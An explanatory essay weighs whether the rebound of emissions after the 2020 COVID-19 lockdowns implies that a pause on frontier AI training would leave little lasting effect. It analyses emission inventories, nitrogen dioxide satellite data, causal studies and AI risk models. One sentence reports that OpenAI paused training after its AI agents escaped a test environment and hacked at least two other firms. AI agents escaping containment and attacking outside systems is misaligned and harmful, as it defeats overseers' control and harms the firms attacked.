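# Did the 2020 COVID-19 lockdowns show that a temporary pause leaves little lasting effect, and what would that mean for a pause on frontier AI training?

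## The question and the terms it needs

In the first months of 2020, governments in most of the world closed schools, shops and borders and told people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19. Carbon dioxide emissions fell as traffic and industry slowed. *Temporary reduction in daily global CO2 emissions during the COVID-19 forced confinement* (Le Quere, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) estimates that by early April they were 17 per cent below their 2019 average. Nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from engines and power stations, also fell, but both rose again after the restrictions eased.

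A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for holding back the development of these models. But if shutting down a large part of the world economy left emissions about where they had been, a few months without new AI models might also have little lasting effect.

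A pause is a halt that lasts until a set date or until a condition is met. Pacing slows the improvement of AI capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) disagrees with that line in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to allow time for an international deal.

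### The inference, step by step

Written out, the argument from lockdowns to AI runs like this, with the evidence that bears on each step:

1. Activity fell sharply in 2020. Emission inventories, which estimate emissions from fuel use and other economic activity, and satellite readings of the air can confirm or refute this.
2. Activity returned when the restrictions ended. The same inventories and satellites bear on this, provided the record runs on for some years after 2020.
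3. It returned because its drivers had not changed. A driver is a lasting cause of an activity, such as a country's stock of petrol cars. A before-and-after record cannot settle the point. That takes causal studies, which compare what happened with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the lockdowns.
4. A pause on frontier AI would also leave its drivers unchanged. No industry-wide pause has ever taken place, so the evidence is indirect: earlier economic shocks, earlier moratoria on research, and delays at single companies, such as the one at Anthropic that Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported.
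5. So a pause on frontier AI would leave little behind. Climate models bear on this, since they can trace what a brief fall in emissions does to the atmosphere. So do the other effects of the lockdowns, mathematical models of AI risk, and whatever can be learned about how companies and governments would spend the time.

The argument that a temporary AI pause would change little is older than the current debate and does not depend on COVID-19. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies for a six-month pause, and the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the debate that followed in *Pause For Thought*. He found almost nobody willing to defend the six-month version, partly because when the pause ends "we're more or less where we are right now". He added that the situation would be worse in two ways. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so companies could afterwards make in one jump the progress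 they would otherwise have made gradually. This is usually called compute overhang, compute being the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on. Any country or company that ignored the pause would also have gained ground on those that kept to it. He set one benefit against these drawbacks, more time for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

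Overhang and lost ground are both lasting effects, though unwelcome ones, so someone who fears either cannot consistently claim that a pause changes nothing. The same people often make both complaints, but the two deserve separate treatment.

The step about AI's drivers looks easy to grant, because a few months without training would not obviously weaken either competition or the growth of computing power. *Pacing the Frontier* describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The standard analysis, named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone risks losing. The compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to earlier work cited in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and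 Development Deadlines* (2026).

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith suggests that competition over AI may not be a true prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. He gives an example in which the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if you race and win, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither of you rushes. You then have a case for racing if your rival is racing, but if your rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and victory may well not be worth that. Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, in which each side wants to do what the other is doing. The numbers are illustrative, and Carlsmith grants that some players may not believe in the danger at all. Still, if the race is even partly a stag hunt, each side's expectations about the other partly drive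 it, and a pause might change those expectations.

### What the lockdowns stopped, and what an AI pause would stop

Le Quere and colleagues ranked lockdowns by strictness, from isolating the sick and limiting long-distance travel, to closing schools, restaurants and other non-essential businesses across a city or region, to national orders that kept everyone but key workers at home. All of these measures restricted what people did but left the equipment in place. Cars stayed parked at home, and power stations kept running at somewhat lower output.

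An AI pause could restrict any of several steps in making and using a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides this process into stages. Pre-training is the first stage of training and usually the largest. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result with narrower sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. Deployment means putting the finished model to work. It can be internal, when the company's own staff use the model, or external, when customers do. Release gives outsiders access to the model.

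During a training pause, companies produce no stronger models, and customers keep the ones they already have. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a pause in which the government would require companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. The group concedes that this would not stop all progress, because companies could prepare training data before the pause to use after it, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, allows for a version that halts only the big training runs on frontier models and a stricter one that also halts small-scale research on capabilities. OpenAI has already paused training at least briefly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that a security breach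 had forced the company to do so, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other firms.

A release pause differs because the model already exists and only outsiders go without it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Holding a model back protects the public from people who would misuse it, but the company can still use it, and companies use their best models to write code for the next ones. To address this, Amodei proposes a waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For a set time after training a frontier model, a company could not use it to improve later models.

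"The labs paused" could mean that AI capability stopped advancing, or that it kept rising as fast as before but out of public view. The second case would be odd to compare with a lockdown, because it would be more like closing the shops while the factories kept running at full capacity.

### Flow, stock and driver

When a tap drips into a plugged bath, the drip is a flow, an amount per unit of time. The water in the bath is a stock, the amount that has accumulated. The worn washer that causes the drip is the driver.

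Now someone shuts off the water to the house for an hour. The drip stops at once, but the water already in the bath stays there. When the supply comes back on, the drip returns at its old rate because nobody changed the washer. That return is a rebound, and it can overshoot if everyone who has been waiting for water turns on a tap at the same moment. Shutting off the water doesn't fix the tap, but it gives a plumber the chance to change the washer, which is the usual reason for doing it.

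Economists use the same picture for the climate. In LSE's *What is meant by ‘stock’ and ‘flow’?*, the tub is the atmosphere, the taps are emissions from human activity, and oceans and plants remove some of the gas. Emissions fell in 2020, but the amount of carbon dioxide in the air kept rising because emissions continued at a lower rate. The World Meteorological Organization's *Carbon dioxide levels continue at record levels, despite COVID-19 lockdown* (2020) describes concentrations as "the result of cumulative past and current emissions".

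AI has flows and stocks too. Training runs and research are flows that add to a stock of capability, meaning the models that exist and the know-how for building stronger ones. A second stock is safety knowledge, the accumulated methods for aligning, inspecting and testing models. Gan builds his model of AI risk around this second stock, reasoning that a method learned now goes on protecting people from later, stronger models. His results depend on how well old methods carry over to new models, which is an open question. Chips are a third stock. A halt to training slows the growth of capability but need not slow the growth of safety knowledge, and it does not by itself stop anyone from making chips.

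### Three things "lasting effect" can mean

A pause could have a lasting effect on the level of activity afterwards, on the accumulated total, or on the date of some later event. It can affect one of these without affecting the others. For example, a factory that normally emits 10 tonnes of a pollutant a month could have three different histories. In the first, it never stops. In the second, it shuts for months 7 to 12 and then returns to 10 tonnes a month. In the third, it shuts for the same six months, emits 15 tonnes a month for a year while it clears its backlog, and then returns to 10.

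| | No halt | Six-month halt | Halt, then a year of catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in month 25 | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Total by the end of month 24 | 240 tonnes | 180 tonnes | 240 tonnes |
| Month in which the total reaches 200 tonnes | 20 | 26 | 22 |

An inspector who visited in month 25 would find no trace of the halt in any of the three. Yet after the plain halt, the total stays 60 tonnes lower permanently, and the factory reaches every threshold above the first 60 tonnes six months late. After ten years it has made 1,140 tonnes instead of 1,200, a gap of 5 per cent, and whether that matters depends on what the product does. If the factory catches up, it passes 200 tonnes two months late and 240 tonnes exactly on time, so no gap remains. Compute overhang, if it is real, would work in the same way. The pause would delay progress, and faster progress afterwards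 would make up some or all of the loss.

People often argue about dates in AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives its whole result as how much later superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would arrive under Amodei's proposal.

This exposes a gap in the five-step argument. The first four steps are all about the level of activity, but the conclusion, that a pause would have little lasting effect, seems to cover the total and the date as well. It may be true of them too, though showing that would take evidence other than the return of traffic and emissions.

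### Delay and durable risk reduction

For AI, we also need to distinguish durable risk reduction from delay. Durable risk reduction is a fall in the total probability of catastrophe that remains after the pause ends, whereas delay moves the same risk to a later date.

In Gan's model, the hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or a probability of about 11 per cent. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Gan also separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having an AI model of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates with every month the model is in use. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable model, and it depends on the size of the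 move, however long the move takes.

Now some invented numbers. Suppose the step to the next big model carries a hazard of 0.5, while today's models carry 0.005 a month.

- If companies take the step now, the probability of catastrophe from it is 39 per cent.
- If they pause for six months, learn nothing and then take it, they face the same 0.5 plus 0.03 from six more months with today's models. The probability comes to 41 per cent.
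- If they pause for six months and learn enough to halve the step hazard, the total is 0.28 and the probability 24 per cent.

Only the last of these is a durable reduction. But three months into the pause, companies that took the step at once have already run the 39 per cent risk, while companies that paused have run about 1.5 per cent, whether or not they are learning anything. Almost any pause looks good if it is judged on a date before it ends. A fair comparison measures the risk in each case up to the same milestone, here the arrival of the more capable model, whenever that comes. The difference between 41 per cent and 24 comes from what changed during the pause, not from its length, so that is what to look for in every piece of evidence, from the lockdowns onwards. Amodei attaches the same condition to his call for slower progress, writing that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".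 Carlsmith's basic case for restraint is that safety progress takes time, even if AI systems end up doing most of the safety research.

Delay may still be worth something if it doesn't change the risk. If a catastrophe is coming either way, delaying it by six months gives everyone six more months of life. But the same delay also postpones any good the technology would do. Although Amodei worries about the pace of AI development, he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

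## What emission inventories and satellites recorded

The 17 per cent fall in global carbon dioxide emissions in early April 2020 was calculated, mostly from government orders and counts of things like traffic, because nobody measured the world's emissions that spring. Countries work out their emissions from fuel statistics and report them as annual totals, often months or years late. Monitoring stations measure carbon dioxide in the air almost as it happens, but plants, soils and weather move so much of the gas around that a few weeks of lower emissions get lost in the natural variation. Satellites that measure carbon dioxide have the same problem.

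### A daily estimate without measurements

Le Quere and colleagues scored lockdowns on a confinement index, which runs from 0, for no restrictions, to 3, for the strictest national orders. They gave daily scores from January to the end of April to 69 countries, which emit 97 per cent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide. They also scored each US state and 30 Chinese provinces.

They then had to estimate how each level of confinement affected each part of the economy, so they looked for data that were already being collected every day or so. For road traffic, they used location data from Apple and congestion data from TomTom, which makes navigation devices. They used aircraft departures for aviation, electricity demand in Europe, India and the United States for power stations, and a British supplier's smart meter data for homes. They had less data on industry, so they relied on coal use in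 China and steel production in the United States to represent factories everywhere. For shops and public buildings, they assumed a fall somewhere between those in traffic and electricity use.

The change in emissions on a given day is then a product of three numbers:

*change = the country's normal daily emissions × the sector's share of them × the change in that sector's activity at that level of confinement*

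A country might normally emit 1 million tonnes a day, a fifth of it from surface transport. A level 3 lockdown halves surface transport, so that sector's emissions fall by 1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1 million tonnes a day. Doing this calculation for six sectors in each country and adding the results gives a figure for the world.

| Sector | Share of world emissions | Change in activity at level 3 | Change in the sector's world emissions on 7 April 2020 |
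|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 44.3% | −15% | −7.4% (3.3 million tonnes a day) |
| Industry | 22.4% | −35% | −19% (4.3 million) |
| Surface transport | 20.6% | −50% | −36% (7.5 million) |
| Homes | 5.6% | +5% | +2.8% (0.2 million) |
| Shops and public buildings | 4.2% | −33% | −21% (0.9 million) |
| Aviation | 2.8% | −75% | −60% (1.7 million) |

Multiplying the second column by the third and adding up the results gives a fall of about 28 per cent for a world entirely at level 3. The estimated fall on the lowest day, 7 April, was 17 per cent, with a range of 11 to 25 per cent. It was smaller because about a tenth of emissions came from places with no restrictions, many other places had only mild ones, and China had already begun to reopen. Individual countries' emissions fell by 26 per cent on average on their own lowest days, which did not coincide. Surface transport made up 43 per cent of the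 global drop. Aviation emissions fell by the largest percentage, but the sector is so small that it contributed no more than a tenth of the drop.

The fall was extreme, but it only returned daily emissions to their 2006 level, and it was about the size of the ordinary swing between winter and summer. The method also cannot separate the effect of government orders from that of people's fear of infection. If people stopped driving out of fear, and would have done so without an order, the calculation still counts their missing journeys as an effect of confinement.

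### The fall over the whole year

In May 2020 Le Quere and colleagues did not yet know how long restrictions would last, so they estimated the year's fall in global CO2 emissions for three cases. The fall would be 4.2 per cent if activity returned to normal by mid-June, 5.3 per cent if it returned to normal by late July, and 7.5 per cent if some restrictions lasted until December.

Later inventories gave figures in the middle of that range. The Global Carbon Project, an international network of researchers that publishes a yearly account of carbon emissions, estimated in its 2021 edition that fossil emissions fell by 5.4 per cent in 2020, or about 1.9 billion tonnes. More than half of that drop had occurred by the end of April. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which compiles energy statistics for governments, put the fall slightly higher, at about 6 per cent, in *After steep drop in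 early 2020, global carbon dioxide emissions have rebounded*.

Part of the gap arises because the IEA's figure covers energy, while the Global Carbon Project also counts cement production, which releases carbon dioxide from heated limestone whatever the fuel. Cement emissions rose slightly in 2020. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) reproduces a series from a later edition of the accounts, in which emissions fell by 5.2 per cent with cement and 5.5 per cent without it. Cement therefore explains perhaps a quarter of a percentage point of the gap, and the rest probably comes from different fuel statistics and later revisions.

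The world total for any one year is uncertain by about 5 per cent either way, which is as large as the fall itself. The fall can still be estimated because most of the error cancels when one year is subtracted from the other. For example, if an inventory uses a slightly high figure for the carbon in a tonne of coal, its totals for 2019 and 2020 will both be too high.

Here is the series since 2019, converted from tonnes of carbon to tonnes of carbon dioxide. The total includes cement and some smaller sources.

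| Year | Total (billion tonnes) | Coal | Oil | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 37.1 | 14.7 | 12.3 | 7.6 |
| 2020 | 35.2 | 14.3 | 10.9 | 7.5 |
| 2021 | 36.9 | 15.0 | 11.5 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 37.5 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 38.1 | 15.6 | 12.3 | 7.8 |
| 2024 | 38.6 | 15.8 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Oil accounted for nearly three-quarters of the fall in emissions in 2020. Emissions from oil fell by 11 per cent, from coal by 3 per cent and from gas by less than 1 per cent. According to the IEA, cars, lorries and planes burned less oil as people travelled less, which cut emissions by around 1 billion tonnes.

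The 450-million-tonne fall in emissions from electricity is harder to attribute entirely to the lockdowns. It happened partly because people used less power and partly because solar and wind farms produced more. Renewable energy grew by 10 per cent in 2020, according to the Global Carbon Project, while total energy demand shrank. Renewables were already expanding quickly before the pandemic, so some of their contribution to the fall would presumably have come anyway.

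### How quickly emissions came back

China locked down and reopened first, and its emissions began to recover in April 2020, when emissions in the rest of the world were at their lowest. Its emissions for the full year were 0.8 per cent higher than in 2019, according to the IEA. India's emissions passed their 2019 level in September, and Brazil's stayed above theirs throughout the last quarter. US emissions were 10 per cent lower for the year, but by December they were close to those of a year earlier.

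Global emissions were 2 per cent, or 60 million tonnes, higher in December 2020 than in December 2019. One month is weak evidence that the effect of the lockdowns had ended, though people often cite the figure as marking that point. In the United States, for instance, cold weather and expensive natural gas had led power companies to use more coal, which has little to do with whether the restrictions had a lasting effect. Many countries also still had restrictions that winter.

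Annual emissions took longer to recover. The Global Carbon Project first estimated that emissions rebounded by 4.2 per cent in 2021, leaving them 1.4 per cent below 2019. In the revised series above, the rebound is 4.9 per cent and the gap is 0.6 per cent.

That small gap is the net result of large changes in opposite directions. China and India each emitted about 4 per cent more in 2021 than in 2019, and Chinese power stations alone added 440 million tonnes. The United States and the European Union were still below their 2019 levels. Emissions from coal and gas were both above their 2019 levels, while emissions from oil were nearly 7 per cent below and those from international aviation were much further below.

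The date of the return depends on the measure. The monthly total was back in December 2020 and the annual total in 2022, but oil did not pass its 2019 level until 2024. A claim that AI development was "back to normal" after a pause would also need to specify what had recovered, since training runs could resume immediately while other parts of the business took much longer.

Emissions have kept rising since. They grew by another 1.2 per cent in 2025, according to Friedlingstein and colleagues' *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, and Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) puts that year's total at 38.4 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects a fall of 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because of a shock to the oil supply. The uncertainty ranges from a fall of 1.5 per cent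 to a rise of 0.6 per cent, so emissions may not fall at all. Ritchie and Rosado, in *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026*, point out that emissions have not yet peaked or begun a consistent decline.

These last totals are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they subtract the carbon dioxide that finished cement slowly reabsorbs from the air and the table's totals do not. The 2026 accounts also use a lower estimate of that reabsorption, which is the main reason the totals for past years have all risen by around 0.3 billion tonnes, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Adding roughly the same amount to 2019, 2020 and 2021 hardly alters the percentage changes between them. Chaining the growth rates is a safer way to compare 2025 with 2019. Emissions rose 4.1 per cent from 2019 to 2024 and a further 1.2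 per cent in 2025, which puts 2025 about 5 per cent above the last year before the pandemic. The projected dip in 2026 would barely change this.

### Nitrogen dioxide, seen from orbit

Nitrogen dioxide provides a separate check because satellites can measure it directly. When engines and furnaces burn fuel at high temperature, nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine, and some of the product becomes nitrogen dioxide. The gas absorbs blue and violet light in a distinctive pattern. A satellite instrument splits sunlight reflected from the Earth into its colours, and the depth of that pattern indicates how much of the gas the light passed through on its way down and back up.

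Analysts correct the satellite measurements for the slanting path of sunlight and the effects of clouds and bright ground. They also subtract the nitrogen dioxide in the stratosphere. The result, called a tropospheric column, is the number of nitrogen dioxide molecules above each square centimetre of ground, up to a height of about ten kilometres. This differs from the concentration people breathe at street level. Most of the lockdown maps came from two instruments, TROPOMI on a European satellite and OMI on an American one. Each passes over a given place about once a day, in the early afternoon, and cannot measure the air beneath thick cloud.

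The gas is useful here because it doesn't last. In daylight, chemical reactions turn most of it into nitric acid within hours, although it survives longer in winter. It is like the earlier bath with the drain wide open, where the water level depends almost entirely on how fast the tap is running. If emissions are steady, the amount in the air is the emission rate multiplied by the average lifetime. If that lifetime is six hours and a city suddenly halves its emissions, then a day, or four lifetimes, later only e<sup>−4</sup>, about 2 per cent, of the excess over the new level is left.

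Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, whereas nitrogen dioxide levels track current activity. A count of training runs after an AI pause would be like the nitrogen dioxide record, since it would show only whether training had resumed.

Maite Bauwens and colleagues at the Royal Belgian Institute for Space Aeronomy compared nitrogen dioxide levels in the first months of 2020 with the same period of 2019. Over Chinese cities the average column was 40 per cent lower, and over some of the worst-hit, including Wuhan, it roughly halved. Western Europe and the United States saw falls of 20 to 38 per cent once their own restrictions began. Over Iran, which had a severe early outbreak but weaker restrictions, they found no clear drop. This slightly supports the view that restrictions on activity, and not the virus alone, reduced the pollution.

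Satellites recorded the rebound in pollution as clearly as the fall. In March 2021 the European Space Agency published maps of nitrogen dioxide over China in three successive Februaries. In Beijing, levels fell by around 35 per cent between February 2019 and February 2020 and were back near the 2019 level in February 2021. In Chongqing, they fell by about 45 per cent and then rose to nearly twice their level before the pandemic. Much of Europe was under renewed restrictions in early 2021, so the same comparison there would not have shown levels before, during and after lockdown.

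Le Quere and colleagues found the satellite record of nitrogen dioxide consistent with their estimates, but warned that it is complex to interpret. The nitrogen dioxide and carbon dioxide records match in direction and timing but not in size. The sizes need not match, because a diesel lorry and a modern power station can emit very different amounts of nitrogen dioxide for each tonne of carbon dioxide. A 40 per cent fall in one gas is therefore a poor guide to the percentage fall in the other.

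### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

Almost every figure so far compares a period in 2020 or later with a period in 2019. These comparisons measure the effect of the lockdowns only if 2020 would otherwise have looked like 2019, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

Nitrogen dioxide falls every year when Chinese factories close for the Lunar New Year. The holiday began on 5 February in 2019, 25 January in 2020 and 12 February in 2021, so the three February maps cover different parts of it. Weather also affects the readings. Wind disperses the gas and sunlight destroys it, so levels can drop in a windy month even if traffic doesn't. Economic recovery alone probably doesn't explain the near-doubling in Chongqing, and weather is a likely factor. Studies that correct for weather generally give different figures from the raw maps.

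Carbon dioxide inventories don't have the wind problem, but they do need an assumption about where emissions were heading. Le Quere and colleagues expected 2020 to be much like 2019 if there had been no pandemic, and statistics at the time showed no growth in 2019. The revised series now has emissions growing by about 1 per cent that year. The choice of baseline turns out to matter a great deal for the total:

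- If emissions would otherwise have stayed at their 2019 level, the world emitted about 0.8 billion tonnes *more* from 2020 to 2024 than it would have done without the pandemic. The later growth more than cancelled the fall.
- If they would have kept growing at 0.9 per cent a year, the average of the five years before the pandemic, the world emitted about 4.2 billion tonnes *less*. That is roughly six weeks of emissions at the 2019 rate.

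The second baseline seems more realistic, given how steadily emissions had been growing. Emissions in 2024 were within 0.5 per cent of that trend, which strongly supports the second step of the argument from lockdowns, that activity returned. But the baseline assumes that the trend would have continued without the pandemic, which nobody could observe.

The inventories are even weaker evidence for the third step, that activity returned *because* its drivers had not changed. Perhaps the lockdowns changed nothing, and people simply went back to their cars and offices. Or perhaps they permanently replaced some flights with video calls, while governments trying to revive their economies paid for new building work that burned more coal. Both histories could produce the same world total in 2022. The figures by fuel show that oil recovered slowly while coal quickly passed its earlier level, which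 fits the second history at least as well as the first.

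## What causal studies attribute to the lockdowns, and why emissions returned

World totals cannot show why emissions returned. That requires knowing how much of the fall the lockdowns caused and what then reversed it. Researchers have done plenty of good work on the size of the lockdowns' effect, nearly all of it on nitrogen dioxide, which monitors and satellites record every day, but much less on the reversal.

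### Weather, season and trend

Weather can reverse the apparent effect of a lockdown on air pollution. Shi, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Abrupt but smaller than expected changes in surface air quality*, report that fine-particle concentrations in Beijing rose by 19 per cent after the lockdown began. When they removed the effect of the weather, which had outweighed the drop in emissions, they found a fall of 19 per cent.

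Southern England had the opposite weather. In *COVID-19 lockdowns highlight a risk of increasing ozone pollution*, Grange, Lee and colleagues write that February 2020 was probably the region's windiest month in over 40 years. The air was therefore unusually clean before the British lockdown started, so comparing April with February understates the fall in pollution due to the lockdown.

Before-and-after comparisons also overstate the lockdowns' effect on nitrogen dioxide because they include the usual spring decline. Lockdowns began between late January in Wuhan and late March in India, as northern cities were coming out of winter. Nitrogen dioxide usually falls in those weeks because people burn less fuel for heating and stronger sunlight changes the chemistry of the air.

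Comparing the same weeks in different years avoids the seasonal problem, but the long-term trend can still distort the result. Grange and colleagues calculate that nitrogen dioxide at European roadsides fell by 1.44 micrograms per cubic metre a year from 2010 to 2019, as vehicles got cleaner. The average of 2016 to 2019 is centred two and a half years before spring 2020, so using it as the baseline would wrongly attribute about 3.6 micrograms of this decline to the lockdowns. That error is about a third of their own estimate of the lockdown effect at roadsides, which is 11 micrograms.

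### Predicting the air without a lockdown

Shi and colleagues studied 11 cities with a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees built from past data. They trained it on hourly pollution and weather readings, then used it to predict each hour's pollution 1,000 times, each time with weather drawn at random from the whole study period. They averaged those predictions to estimate what the pollution would have been in typical weather.

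Next they compared the second and third weeks before each lockdown with the second to fifth weeks after it began. They left out the week on either side of the start date because behaviour was changing quickly. To remove the season, they subtracted the usual change:

*lockdown effect = change in 2020 − average change in the same weeks of 2016 to 2019*

Monitors in Wuhan recorded a fall of 47 per cent, or 44 per cent after correcting for the weather. Levels had fallen by about 10 per cent in the same weeks of earlier years, leaving 34 per cent attributable to the lockdown. In an article for The Conversation, the team contrasts this with an earlier claim that emissions in Wuhan fell by up to 90 per cent.

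| City | Fall in nitrogen dioxide after correcting for weather | Fall attributed to the lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 53% | 51% (± 5) |
| Madrid | 50% | 35% (± 21) |
| Wuhan | 44% | 34% (± 7) |
| Paris | 34% | 26% (± 7) |
| Beijing | 33% | 19% (± 9) |
| New York | 23% | 17% (± 8) |
| Los Angeles | 24% | 10% (± 6) |
| London | 18% | 8% (± 8) |

These readings come from monitors away from busy roads. The seasonal correction barely changes the apparent effect in Delhi but removes more than half of it in London and Los Angeles, and the London figure is compatible with no effect.

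Many people expected nitrogen dioxide to fall further, given how empty the roads were. One reason it didn't is that private car use in London fell by about 80 per cent, but use of heavy lorries, which emit far more per vehicle, fell by only 30 to 40 per cent. Another reason is chemical. Engines emit mostly nitric oxide, which reacts with ozone to form nitrogen dioxide. When there is less nitric oxide, a larger share of it is converted, so nitrogen dioxide falls by less than emissions do. More ozone, a harmful pollutant at ground level, is also left in the air, and ozone levels rose in most of the 11 cities.

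One weakness of this design is the choice of start date. Shi and colleagues used the official date everywhere, but they accept that behaviour may have changed earlier in places such as London. If it did, their "before" weeks include part of the fall, and the estimate is too low.

Grange and colleagues used the same kind of algorithm differently, to forecast business-as-usual pollution at 246 monitors in 102 urban areas across 34 European countries. They trained it on data from January 2018 to mid-February 2020, then gave it the actual weather from then until the end of July. The estimated effect is the difference between the forecast and the actual readings. When movement was most restricted, nitrogen dioxide was 34 per cent below the forecast at roadsides and 32 per cent below it elsewhere in cities. Ozone was 30 per cent above the forecast at roadsides and 21 per cent above it elsewhere.

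The forecasts were already off by an average of about 16 per cent in the second half of February, before any European country had locked down. The team shifted all the forecasts to remove this error. That is correct if the weather caused the error, but they think the most likely cause is that economic activity had already slowed. In that case, the correction removes part of what they wanted to measure.

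Both studies find a fall, but they differ on its size. Away from busy roads, Shi and colleagues attribute a fall of 26 per cent to the lockdown in Paris, 11 per cent in Berlin and 8 per cent in London. For France, Germany and the United Kingdom, Grange and colleagues get 44, 22 and 37 per cent. Some difference is to be expected because each national figure covers several cities, but the baselines probably contribute too, at least for London and Berlin. For those cities, Shi and colleagues use "before" weeks in the first half of March, when people may already have been going out less, while Grange and colleagues set their forecasts to match the second half of February. For Paris, the "before" weeks begin in late February, so the baseline probably explains less of the gap. Even with careful weather correction, the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of two or more in some places. There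 is little doubt that there was an effect, though. *The impact of COVID-19 lockdown on air pollution*, a systematic review of studies from Europe and North America, counted 89 estimates for nitrogen dioxide, of which 83 were reductions.

### Why 1,851 cities give a much smaller number

Restrictions varied widely between countries and from month to month, so researchers could also test whether stricter lockdowns cleaned the air more. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *More stringent COVID restrictions linked with better air quality* describes the largest such study, which covered 1,851 cities of more than 300,000 people in 149 countries. The researchers combined satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide with records of how strict the rules were, and allowed for the weather. They found that nitrogen dioxide fell by 4.9 per cent under strict restrictions, with an interval of 2.2 to 7.6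 per cent.

This looks hard to reconcile with the figures for single cities. Calafiore, Macdonald and Singleton (2022), in *Decomposing the Temporal Signature of Nitrogen Dioxide Declines during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, list earlier estimates of around 30 per cent for parts of Wuhan, the United States and Europe, more than 50 per cent for Delhi and up to 78 per cent for Mumbai. Several things probably explain the gap:

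- Researchers tend to study cities where something dramatic happened. If 300 of the 1,851 cities had falls of 30 per cent and the rest had none, the average would be 4.9 per cent.
- A satellite reading includes gas that did not come from the city. In New York, the amount seen from orbit fell by about 24 per cent when the city's emissions fell by about 35 per cent, according to Tzortziou, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Declines and peaks in NO2 pollution during the multiple waves*.
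- City studies usually look at the strictest few weeks. An average over the whole time that strict rules applied also includes the weeks when people were drifting back to normal.
- Many of the city figures come from simple before-and-after comparisons, with all the problems described above.

The estimated drop also depends on how places are weighted. *Global fine-scale changes in ambient NO2 during COVID-19 lockdowns* estimates the nitrogen dioxide people breathe at ground level in more than 200 cities, and gives more weight to places where more people live. By that measure, levels were 29 per cent lower in countries with strict lockdowns than in countries without them. The 4.9 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for the sky over an average city but a poor one for the air on a main road in Madrid.

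But governments brought in their strictest rules when the outbreak was at its worst, which is also when people had most reason to stay at home voluntarily. Some of the effect attributed to strict rules may therefore have come from fear of the virus.

### Cities with and without a lockdown

China locked down about a third of its cities, and He, Pan and Tanaka compared them with the rest using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose an air pollution index falls from 100 to 70 in the locked-down cities and from 90 to 80 in the others. The estimated effect of the lockdown is then 20 points, because 10 points of the 30-point improvement would presumably have happened anyway, from spring weather or the New Year holiday. In the actual data, the locked-down cities improved by 19.84 points on China's air quality index relative to the others within weeks. Fine particles fell by 14 micrograms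 per cubic metre.

The method relies on the assumptions that the two groups would have followed the same path without lockdowns and, as Shi and colleagues point out, that the lockdowns did not affect the comparison cities. The second assumption is doubtful for China in February 2020, because a factory that closes in one city stops ordering parts from another, and people everywhere were afraid of the virus. If 5 of the 10 points in the invented example came from effects like these, the true effect would be 25, not 20. Considering this problem alone, the estimate for China is more likely to be too low than too high.

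Every city in the United Kingdom was locked down, so Calafiore and colleagues had no real comparison group. Instead, they used five years of pollution and weather records from each monitoring station to forecast 2020 without a lockdown, then compared the actual readings with the forecast. Nitrogen dioxide fell most during commuting hours and closely followed the number of people travelling to workplaces. When the government reopened the economy in stages from May, levels were still low but rose quickly as people started moving again. A forecast is weaker than a real comparison group because it would miss any unrelated change in 2020, and the comparison would then attribute that change to the lockdown. The larger fall during commuting hours makes this explanation less likely.

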